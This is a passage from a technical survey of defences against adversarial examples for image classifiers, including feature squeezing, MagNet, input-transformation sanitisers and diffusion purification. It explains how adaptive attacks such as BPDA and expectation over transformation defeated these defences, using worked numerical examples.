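$$\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

With one bit, every pixel of a greyscale image becomes black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. Five bits give 32 levels, spaced 0.032 apart. If an attacker lowers a pixel from 0.40 to 0.39, both values round to 0.387 and the change disappears. But raising the pixel from 0.40 to 0.41 moves the rounded value to 0.419, a change three times as large as the attacker's. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detectors, warns that a badly built squeezer can enlarge an attack in this way.

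The other kind of squeezing smooths the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a 2 × 2 window holds the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, the median is 0.1, so an isolated white dot vanishes. A non-local means filter searches a wider area for patches similar to the one around a pixel and averages them.

Colour reduction removes small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing removes large changes to a few, so they suit different attacks. On MNIST, reducing images to one-bit colour caught every example of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack but only about 56% of examples of their L0 attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels. A 3 × 3 median filter caught 89% to 100% of the L0 examples, depending on the target class.

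The detector therefore uses several squeezers $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and keeps the largest difference. If $g(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, the score is

$$s(x)=\max_k\,\big\|g(x)-g(q_k(x))\big\|_1 .$$

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. It ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, when each prediction puts all its probability on a different class. Since both vectors sum to 1, the distance is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes.

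Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in the training half of their data score above it. The threshold depends heavily on how well the classifier tolerates squeezing. On MNIST, with one-bit colour and a 2 × 2 median filter, it is 0.0029. On CIFAR-10, with five-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means, it is 1.1402. One-bit colour disrupts predictions on clean CIFAR-10 photographs so badly that the threshold rises to 1.9997, and the detector then catches only 1.3% of successful attacks.

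### Three worked examples

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, cat, dog and ship, and the defender uses the CIFAR-10 squeezers and threshold. All three images below show a cat. The predictions are invented and list the probabilities of cat, dog and ship in that order. The number after each squeezed prediction is its L1 distance from the original prediction.

| Image | Original | Five-bit colour | Median filter | Non-local means | Score |
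|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 (0.02) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (0.40) | 0.80, 0.16, 0.04 (0.20) | 0.40 |
| Confident attack | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 0.25, 0.73, 0.02 (0.46) | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 (1.68) | 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 (1.08) | 1.68 |
| Hesitant attack | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 (0.10) | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 (0.90) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (0.60) | 0.90 |

The clean image passes. Its distance under the median filter is |0.90 − 0.70| + |0.08 − 0.25| + |0.02 − 0.05| = 0.40, well below the threshold of 1.1402. The detector rejects the confident attack, though only the median filter moves the prediction by more than the threshold.

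The hesitant attack makes the classifier label the image a dog and also passes the detector. Two of the squeezed copies get the correct label, but the largest distance is 0.90, below the threshold of 1.1402. At that threshold, at least 57 percentage points of probability have to move to trigger the detector. An attacker who leaves 0.43 or more on the true class therefore evades the detector if the squeezer only moves probability back towards that class.

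Rejecting every image whose label changes would catch the hesitant attack. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* describes a detector by Liang and colleagues that works this way. But on CIFAR-10, the median filter lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so it must change the label of at least 5.5% of them. With that squeezer alone, the rule would exceed the 5% false-alarm target.

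An adversarial input can also evade detection if the classifier remains highly confident in the wrong class after squeezing. If the classifier gives dog a probability of 0.99 on the unsqueezed input and 0.95 on every squeezed copy, the score is only about 0.08. The later attacks on feature squeezing exploit this weakness.

### Detection rates and weak spots

Xu and colleagues tested eleven unaware attacks, counting different targets of the same method separately, with 100 starting images for each. They left out one attack on MNIST and two on ImageNet. They used half of the images to set the threshold and the other half to measure the rates. The detection rates below cover only attacks that fooled the classifier.

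| Dataset | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

Detection rates differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example of the targeted L2 attack but only 21% of successful fast gradient sign examples and 55% of examples from the iterative version, which takes many smaller steps. On ImageNet, it caught 43% of the fast gradient sign examples and 64% of the iterative ones. Both attacks are older and simpler than Carlini and Wagner's.

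Xu and colleagues suspect that the simple attacks escape detection because they make larger changes. Their measurements fit this explanation for the one-step attack but not for the iterative one. On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack had a mean L2 distortion of 0.37. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack had a larger distortion, 0.45 to 0.53, yet the detector caught at least 98% of its examples. The iterative attack may be harder to detect because it keeps increasing the classifier's error within a fixed limit on distortion, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attacks search for the smallest change that works, and a change that is barely large enough is easier to undo.

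In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) similarly attribute the success of squeezing against these attacks partly to the attackers' effort to change as little as possible. Their results also show how much the detector depends on a good classifier. With a CIFAR-10 network that was only 78.3% accurate on the test images, a single median filter caught 95% of attacks but rejected 20% of harmless images. They attribute this to the network's unstable predictions for clean images.

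Feature squeezing also misses some newer attacks that aren't designed to evade it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* used it as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and measured how often it correctly identified images as clean or attacked. Its accuracy was 86% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 61% for the fast gradient sign method. For blurring, rotation and changes to the image's frequencies, it was between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced test set. Smoothing cannot undo a rotation, and blurring an already blurred image changes it little. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival detector, but the weakness against the fast gradient sign method agrees with the original feature squeezing results.

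### Fewer false alarms and the comparison with MagNet

As on MNIST, lowering the false-positive rate costs many detections on CIFAR-10. Cutting it from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced detection from 84.53% to 61.88%.

Xu and colleagues chose the lower false-positive rates on both datasets to match those of MagNet, a detector that compares each image with a copy rebuilt by a trained neural network. They ran MagNet on the same classifiers and attacks, then adjusted their own thresholds until the rates agreed.

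| Dataset | False-positive rate of both | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

Because the false-positive rates are matched, this comparison is more useful than comparing detection rates from separate papers. Neither detector does better on both datasets, but feature squeezing has the advantage of needing no training. The false-positive rates are rough estimates. The test half contained only about 500 clean MNIST images, so 0.40% amounts to two false alarms, and a different sample could easily have given none or five.

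### Detecting attempts that fail

Xu and colleagues also wanted to catch attackers before they succeed. An attacker who can only send queries to an online classifier may need many attempts, and a defender who notices the failures can block the account. The detector rejected 20% of failed attempts on MNIST, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet. These rates are far lower than for successful attacks because a failed attempt doesn't change the label, and squeezing it usually doesn't either.

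If the detector caught each failed attempt independently with a probability of 22%, it would have a 92% chance of raising at least one alarm over ten attempts. But at a false-positive rate of 4.93%, a harmless user who sends ten images would also have a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The defender would have to count alarms per user instead of acting on the first.

The evidence for the colour datasets is limited. Only about 25 of the 1,100 attempts on CIFAR-10 failed to fool the classifier, and about half of those were used for testing, so the 22% comes from roughly a dozen images. These images were also the final results of attacks on a known model, whereas an attacker who searches by queries would send many intermediate images. A full-knowledge attacker can run the search on a private copy of the model and send only the image that works.

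### The adaptive attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They adapted the optimisation attack of the previous section by running two copies of the classifier in parallel, one on the image and one on its smoothed version. Each step followed the gradients of both copies, which moved the image closer to being mislabelled both with and without smoothing.

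Colour reduction needed a different method. Rounding erases small changes in a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. He and colleagues computed the gradient without this squeezer and checked at each step whether the image fooled the classifier and scored below the threshold. They restarted the search from several randomly altered copies of the image and kept the successful result with the least distortion.

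The attack succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST the mean L2 distortion was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an unprotected classifier, so the detector made the attack much more conspicuous. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60, compared with 0.21. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a mean score of 0.168 and the clean originals a mean of 0.225, so on average the detector would have scored the adversarial images as more normal than the originals.

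These distortions are enough for an attack, but smaller ones may also work. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed a distortion of 0.95 to defeat colour reduction alone, but only 0.60 to defeat the combined detector. An image with such a low combined score will usually fool the classifier after colour reduction too, so their search probably missed a smaller distortion that defeats colour reduction alone.

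### Whether weak defences add up

Feature squeezing combines several weak defences in the hope that no single attack can defeat them all. He et al. tested this strategy on feature squeezing and two other combinations. On MNIST, fooling the combined squeezers required only 23% more distortion than fooling one-bit colour reduction alone. Median smoothing by itself added little protection, and a 5 × 5 filter made the attack easier, cutting the required distortion from 1.38 to 0.61.

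The second combination, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses one general classifier and a set of specialists, each trained to tell apart a subset of the classes. The defender distrusts an image when the classifiers disagree. He et al. attacked this defence by summing the losses of the general classifier and all the specialists that could recognise the target class. They made all of these classifiers agree on the wrong class with a mean distortion of 2.50, which is 81% more than they needed to fool a single classifier.

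They assembled the third combination themselves from three detectors in the previous section: Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' detector on the inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues' density score. It rejected an image if any of the three did. Evading it on CIFAR-10 raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, but people still could not see the changes to the images.

He and colleagues suggest that combinations fail because an attack on one detector often evades the others, but their measurements only partly support this. Examples made to evade Gong's or Metzen's detector also evaded the density score more than 90% of the time, but those made to evade the density score evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. The attack that defeated the combination targeted all three detectors at once. Transfer between detectors may explain why that attack needed so little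 extra distortion, but the attack did not depend on it.

### The reply and what it left out

Xu and colleagues ran the attack code against their own MNIST classifier and detector. Their new threshold of 0.0029 was about a hundred times stricter than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had taken from an earlier version of the work. At the new threshold, the attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class would do, 44% when the target was the next digit, and 24% when the target was the class with the lowest predicted probability. It also took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary attack.

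The attack could change any pixel by any amount, and some of the results no longer looked like digits. In the second part of the reply, Xu and colleagues therefore cut every change back to at most 0.3, a common limit for MNIST. The success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and to zero for both targeted ones.

Cutting the changes back to the limit after the search is a poor test, because the attacker did not search for an image within that limit. The ordinary L2 attack on the undefended network changes the most altered pixel by 0.66 to 0.73 on average, so the limit would interfere with that attack too. A fair test would enforce the limit throughout the search.

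The limit probably still helps on MNIST, because a change of 0.3 cannot move a pixel across the 0.5 cutoff unless the pixel starts between 0.2 and 0.8, and most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. The attacker therefore has little control over the one-bit copy, which the classifier will usually label correctly. To pass the detector, the prediction on the unsqueezed image would have to stay within 0.0029 of that correct prediction, which leaves almost no room for a wrong label.

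Xu and colleagues also proposed choosing the squeezers at random, so that the attacker cannot know exactly which operation the defender will apply. They drew the black-and-white cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then tested an attacker who tries to evade cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once. The table gives the success rates with no limit on distortion.

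| Attacker's target | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next digit | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Attacking just three cutoffs recovered much of the lost success rate, and when the target was the least likely class, it succeeded more often than the original attack did against the fixed detector. The images became more distorted, and the mean L2 distortion for untargeted attacks rose from 2.80 to 3.63. These success rates are probably not the highest possible, because an attacker could include more cutoffs, much as Carlini and Wagner averaged over many random copies of a network to defeat dropout.

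In their reply, Xu and colleagues tested the attack only on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because they lacked a version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code. This matters because the argument about a stricter threshold does not carry over to CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 1.1402. He and colleagues had reached a mean score of 0.168, far below that threshold, although they used a different classifier and different squeezers.

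### Later attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested the CIFAR-10 detector with the original classifiers, squeezers and thresholds. They used the ordinary optimisation attack, which is not designed around the detector, and raised its confidence $\kappa$ so that the wrong class would keep its lead after squeezing. The table shows the joint success rates on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with the mean distortion of the untargeted attacks.

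| Confidence $\kappa$ | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class | L2 distortion | L-infinity distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

The first row shows a gap in the original tests. Xu and colleagues had used a confidence of 10 but run Carlini and Wagner's attacks only with a chosen target class. When the attacks could produce any wrong class, about a third got past the detector at the same confidence.

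Higher confidence requires more distortion, about five times as much at $\kappa=50$ as at $\kappa=10$. Sharma and Chen judged the changes at $\kappa=50$ barely visible in examples from the elastic-net version of the attack, which performed similarly. The iterative gradient-sign attack, which the detector already handled poorly, evaded detection every time once it could change each pixel by 0.07. That is about 18 of the 255 brightness steps, more than the 8 that later CIFAR-10 studies commonly allow but far below the 0.3 in the reply.

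On MNIST the same approach succeeded 87% to 100% of the time at $\kappa=40$, depending on the target. But the most altered pixel changed by more than 0.8 on average, so these results do not show that an attacker could succeed within the 0.3 limit. The reply may therefore hold for MNIST under that limit, but not for CIFAR-10, where attackers can evade the detector without including it in their objective. Sharma and Chen did not test random squeezers.

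For ImageNet, the evidence concerns single squeezers. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) describes attacks that fool a classifier while leaving its explanation, a map of the image regions that influenced the decision, looking normal. To evade smoothing, the attacker adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions before and after smoothing. For colour reduction, the attacker first searches among the squeezed images, taking steps large enough to cross the rounding levels, then looks for a slightly altered original whose prediction matches that of the squeezed image found. This gives the search a direction, which rounding had removed in the attack by He and colleagues.

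| Squeezer | Detection before adaptation | Detection after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit colour | 84% to 94% | 12% to 29% |
| Three-bit colour | 88% to 89% | 14% to 36% |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 99% | 3% to 17% |
| Non-local means | 75% | 29% to 52% |

Each range covers attacks on two methods of producing the explanation. The attacker had to meet a requirement on the explanation as well as fool the classifier and the squeezer, so an attacker who did not care about the explanation might do better. But the joint detector rejects an image if any squeezer moves the prediction too far, and *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* does not report how many of these images would pass several squeezers together. The CIFAR-10 results make it likely that a stronger attack would also defeat the joint detector on ImageNet, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

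## Cleaning images before classification

A sanitiser gives the classifier a simplified image in place of the original, whereas feature squeezing uses the simplified image only for comparison. When this works, the user gets the correct label instead of a refusal. Researchers judge a sanitiser by its accuracy on clean images and by its robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

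### Blurring

Li and colleagues, who proposed the chain of classifiers on hidden layers, also suggested blurring each image with a 3 × 3 average, which they called "overly simplistic". Carlini and Wagner found that the blur undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. Higher-confidence attacks got past the blur but required about three times as much distortion.

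An attacker who knows about the blur can bypass it. Averaging nine pixels is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner defined a new network $F'(x)=F(\mathrm{blur}(x))$ and ran the ordinary attack on it. The mean distortion was no higher than for the unprotected network. The attacker can use the gradient of $F'$ to find changes that survive averaging. Brightening a single pixel by 0.09 raises nine blurred pixels by only 0.01 each, but brightening a whole patch by 0.09 raises the blurred pixels inside it by the full 0.09.

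### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, replaced the fixed blur with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a simpler internal representation. They trained it only on clean images. Like Ma and colleagues, they assumed that natural images lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and expected the autoencoder to produce images near that surface. It should therefore make large changes to inputs far from the surface and slight corrections to those nearby.

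MagNet uses the autoencoder both as a detector and as a sanitiser. The detector's score is the reconstruction error,

$$E(x)=\|x-\mathrm{AE}(x)\|_p ,$$

and MagNet rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used two such detectors and set each threshold so that at most 0.1% of 5,000 clean images, or five images, exceeded it. If the image passes, the classifier receives $\mathrm{AE}(x)$ instead of $x$.

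On CIFAR-10, MagNet adds two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for $x$ and $\mathrm{AE}(x)$, much as feature squeezing does. Very confident predictions can hide a difference between the two, so MagNet first divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, either 10 or 40. At a temperature of 10, a class whose logit is 10 higher than the runner-up's is about 2.7 times as probable, instead of about 22,000 times, so a change in that lead is easier to see in the probabilities.

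MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often MagNet blocked Carlini and Wagner's attacks, either by rejecting the image or by labelling it correctly, when the attacker was unaware of it.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| L-infinity | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| L0 | 92.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet's autoencoder can usually repair low-confidence adversarial examples, which lie near the natural images. Its detectors handle high-confidence examples, which lie further away and have a large reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10, MagNet was weaker at medium confidence, where the repair had begun to fail and the detectors did not yet respond, but it still blocked more than 80% of L2 attacks there. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less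 effective against the elastic-net attack, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence.

Meng and Chen also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the autoencoder. They removed the detectors and attacked the autoencoder and classifier as a single network, and accuracy fell to almost zero. They argued that no known defence could withstand such an attacker and proposed choosing the autoencoder at random instead. They trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with a penalty for similarity between them, and picked one for each test. Accuracy was about 81% against attacks made for one of the eight.

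This figure follows almost entirely from the chance that the defender picks an autoencoder the attacker did not use. Accuracy was about 93% in that case and zero otherwise, and seven eighths of 93% is 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attacker who tries to fool all eight autoencoders at once.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested such an attacker, who has the classifier but only limited knowledge of MagNet. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimised

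$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(R_j(x'))_i-Z(R_j(x'))_t,\,-\kappa\Big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

Here $R_j(x')$ is the image after cleaning by autoencoder $j$, and $D_j$ and $\tau_j$ are the score and threshold of detector $j$. The middle term falls as the classifier favours the target class $t$ on every cleaned copy, and the last term is zero once the image passes every detector. Carlini and Wagner set their own thresholds to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the defender's rate on MNIST, so that any image passing their detectors would probably pass the defender's too.

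The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and on all CIFAR-10 images. Mean distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. These increases may be larger than necessary, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, the confidence or the thresholds. As with dropout, an image that fools many random versions of a defence usually fools a new one.

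The same paper shows that a sanitiser can increase the distortion in an adversarial image. APE-GAN cleans images with a network trained to turn adversarial examples back into normal-looking ones. Carlini and Wagner attacked this network and the classifier together and succeeded every time. The adversarial images were a mean distance of 4.3 from the originals, and cleaning increased this to 5.8. It also made faint lines from the attack more visible.

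### Compression, cropping and rebuilt images

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) expected attackers to compute gradients through a sanitiser whenever they could, so they looked for operations that have no usable gradient and involve random choices. They tested five on ImageNet. Three were simple: reducing colour to three bits, JPEG compression at quality 75, and cropping. For cropping, the defender cuts 30 random 90 × 90 squares from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each one, and averages the classifier's predictions.

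Their fourth method, total variation minimisation, discards about half of the pixel values at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. The rebuilt image $z$ minimises

$$\|M\odot(z-x)\|_2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where the mask $M$ is 1 for the values that the defender keeps and 0 elsewhere. $\mathrm{TV}(z)$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns of pixels. In one dimension, a row with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 has a total variation of 0.2, and a uniform row has none. The formula therefore favours smooth images that still match the remaining pixels.

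The fifth method, image quilting, rebuilds the whole input from pieces of clean photographs. The defender collects a million 5 × 5 pixel patches from such photographs, replaces each part of the input with a similar patch, and joins the patches along seams that are hard to see. In the randomised version, the defender picks at random from the ten most similar patches. The resulting image should contain no patterns that only an attacker would add.

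These methods work better if the classifier trains on images transformed in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of three retrained networks. The attacker had each network's parameters but did not know that the defender would transform the input. The attack changed the images by about 6% of their L2 norm.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
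| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

An ordinary network of the same design is about 76% accurate on clean images, so the defender loses 6 to 11 points of accuracy even without an attack. Guo and colleagues call this a grey-box test, but in this report's terms it is an unaware attack. They argued that even an attacker who knew about total variation minimisation and quilting would find them hard to defeat, because both are random and difficult to differentiate.

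### Attacking through a step with no useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the exact gradient. Let $g$ be the sanitiser and $f$ the classifier. Most sanitisers return an image that resembles the input, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that $g$ changes nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_v f(v)\Big|_{v=g(x)} .$$

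At each step the attacker runs the real sanitiser $g$ on the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the original. Athalye and colleagues call this backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the backward pass, the attacker can replace $g$ with any smooth function that behaves roughly like it. The steps above use the simplest replacement, the identity function.

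Suppose the sanitiser rounds one pixel to the nearest tenth, and the correct class leads by $1.1-2v$ when the classifier receives the value $v$. The pixel starts at 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, so the lead is 0.1 and the label is correct. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack doesn't change the pixel. With BPDA, the attacker instead uses the classifier's own slope, −2, which shows that brightening the pixel reduces the lead. Two steps of 0.02 bring the pixel to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the lead becomes −0.1 and the label is wrong.

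The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must still run the real sanitiser on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. Warren He and colleagues had earlier used a similar shortcut against colour reduction in feature squeezing.

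### Attacking a random sanitiser

Random choices cause a different problem, because a change that fools the classifier on one crop may fail on the next. Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by optimising the average over the defender's random choices, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT. If $t$ is a transformation drawn from the defender's distribution $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

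so the attacker can draw a few transformations at each step and average their gradients.

Suppose the defender picks one of three crops at random, and the correct class leads by 1 on each crop. The table shows how fast the lead changes as the attacker brightens either of two pixels.

| Pixel | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | −6 | +2 | +2 | −0.67 |
| Second pixel | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

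An attacker who looks only at crop A would brighten the first pixel. Raising it by 0.6 cuts the lead to −2.6 on crop A but increases it to 2.2 on the others, so the attack works one time in three. An attacker who averages over the crops would brighten the second pixel instead. Raising it by 0.6 brings the lead to −0.2 on every crop, so the attack works whichever crop the defender picks.

Xie and colleagues proposed a sanitiser that randomly resizes each ImageNet image and places it at a random position inside a black frame, with about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left the classifier 32.8% accurate. They called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible". EOT makes such an attack practical by sampling new combinations at every step instead of working through them all. It cut accuracy to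 zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the defence in all ten trials.

### Accuracy before and after the new attacks

Athalye and colleagues attacked the five methods of Guo and colleagues, using EOT against cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both together against total variation minimisation and quilting. They also attacked PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its developers had dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole process, because those gradients vanish and take a lot of computation, but BPDA avoids computing them.

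| Sanitiser | Dataset | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Guo and colleagues' methods | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Changing an image by 1% of its norm, the smallest change Guo and colleagues had considered, was enough to defeat their methods. The attacker also reached a chosen target class every time, which is harder than causing just any error. Athalye and colleagues add that the defence may be stronger if the attacker lacks full details of the quilting process. That would not make it resistant to an attacker who has those details, and an attacker without them could still build a substitute, as Carlini and Wagner did for MagNet.

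Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest image a generative network can produce, held up better, and BPDA succeeded against it only 45% of the time. But Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it. Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from its imperfect search for the closest image. This result also weakens the idea behind MagNet, because moving an image onto the surface of natural-looking images does not guarantee a correct label.

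### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a much better generative model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it can create a new image by starting from pure noise and denoising in many small steps. Their method, DiffPure, starts part of the way through. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, which should drown out the attacker's changes, and then denoises the result before classification. The noisy image is

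$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon ,$$

where $x_a$ is the input, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time $t^*$ goes from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. The formula multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps can shift it by at most 0.063 on this scale, about a fifth of the noise. Large shapes survive because they cover many pixels, and the diffusion model regenerates the fine detail from what it has learned about natural images.

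More noise hides the attack better but also destroys more of the image. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% against an attack that combines BPDA and EOT. As $t^*$ grows, clean accuracy falls steadily, while robust accuracy rises and then falls once the denoised image no longer shows the original object clearly.

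Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases. They also prove a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, which is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. This bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise, so it limits the damage done by purification but doesn't show that purification removes the attack. Neither theorem guarantees the correct label, so the evidence that DiffPure works comes from experiments.

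In the first tests of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and let it change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable classifier trained on adversarial examples without extra data. It also worked against attacks it hadn't been prepared for. With a different network, its robust accuracy was 55% against an attack that bends the image slightly, compared with 4.8% for a classifier trained on L-infinity attacks. But purification is slow, and Nie and colleagues consider it unsuitable for real-time use.

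### Why the gradient is hard to compute

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the original image, which requires backpropagating through every denoising step. Each step runs a large neural network, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The gradient can also shrink or explode. If each of 50 steps multiplies it by 0.9, only 0.5% of it is left at the end, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 117-fold.

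Nie and colleagues saved memory by using the adjoint method, in which the attacker solves a second equation that retraces the denoising path from the clean end to the noisy one and computes the gradient along the way. The attacker doesn't need to store the path, so memory use stays constant however many steps there are. But the computed gradient is close to the true one only if the solver's numerical error is small. An inaccurate gradient weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger, and readers can't detect the problem from the robust accuracy alone.

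BPDA avoids the calculation but does not suit diffusion models well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how several sanitisers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image almost unchanged, so treating them as the identity function gives a useful gradient. Diffusion models alter even clean images considerably, so the approximation fails. The same study found that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths or redirects the attacker's changes.

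Nie and colleagues' own results show this effect. With the same classifier, the same $t^*$ of 0.1 and the same limit on distortion, they measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 81.4% under BPDA with EOT and 70.6% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The attacks differ in other ways too, but the gap of nearly 11 points shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack.

### How the reported robustness fell

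Randomness also accounts for part of DiffPure's robustness. Nie and colleagues tried a version that denoises without adding fresh noise at each step. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy dropped from 70.6% to 39.9%. Their attack averaged the gradient over 20 random runs to handle the randomness, though perhaps not well enough.

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and presents an attack designed to overcome these problems. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a comprehensive later evaluation found researchers had overestimated the gains from diffusion models. It also cites a test in which robustness fell to 16.8% in a deterministic setting.

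A real defender draws new noise for every image, and the attacker can't know it in advance, so the 16.8% figure does not measure what an ordinary attacker would achieve. It does suggest that most of the protection comes from unpredictability and much less from removing the attack. In practice, that protection depends on how well the attacker can average over the noise, and EOT had already defeated simpler random sanitisers this way. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, points out that defences tested without strong, tailored attacks have often turned out weaker than reported.

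Some recent tests still use attacks that don't account for the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) ran AutoAttack on an ImageNet classifier alone and then purified the resulting images. DiffPure restored much of the lost accuracy. This confirms that purification disrupts such attacks, as the 3 × 3 blur also did, but it provides little evidence about attackers who include the purifier when computing the attack.

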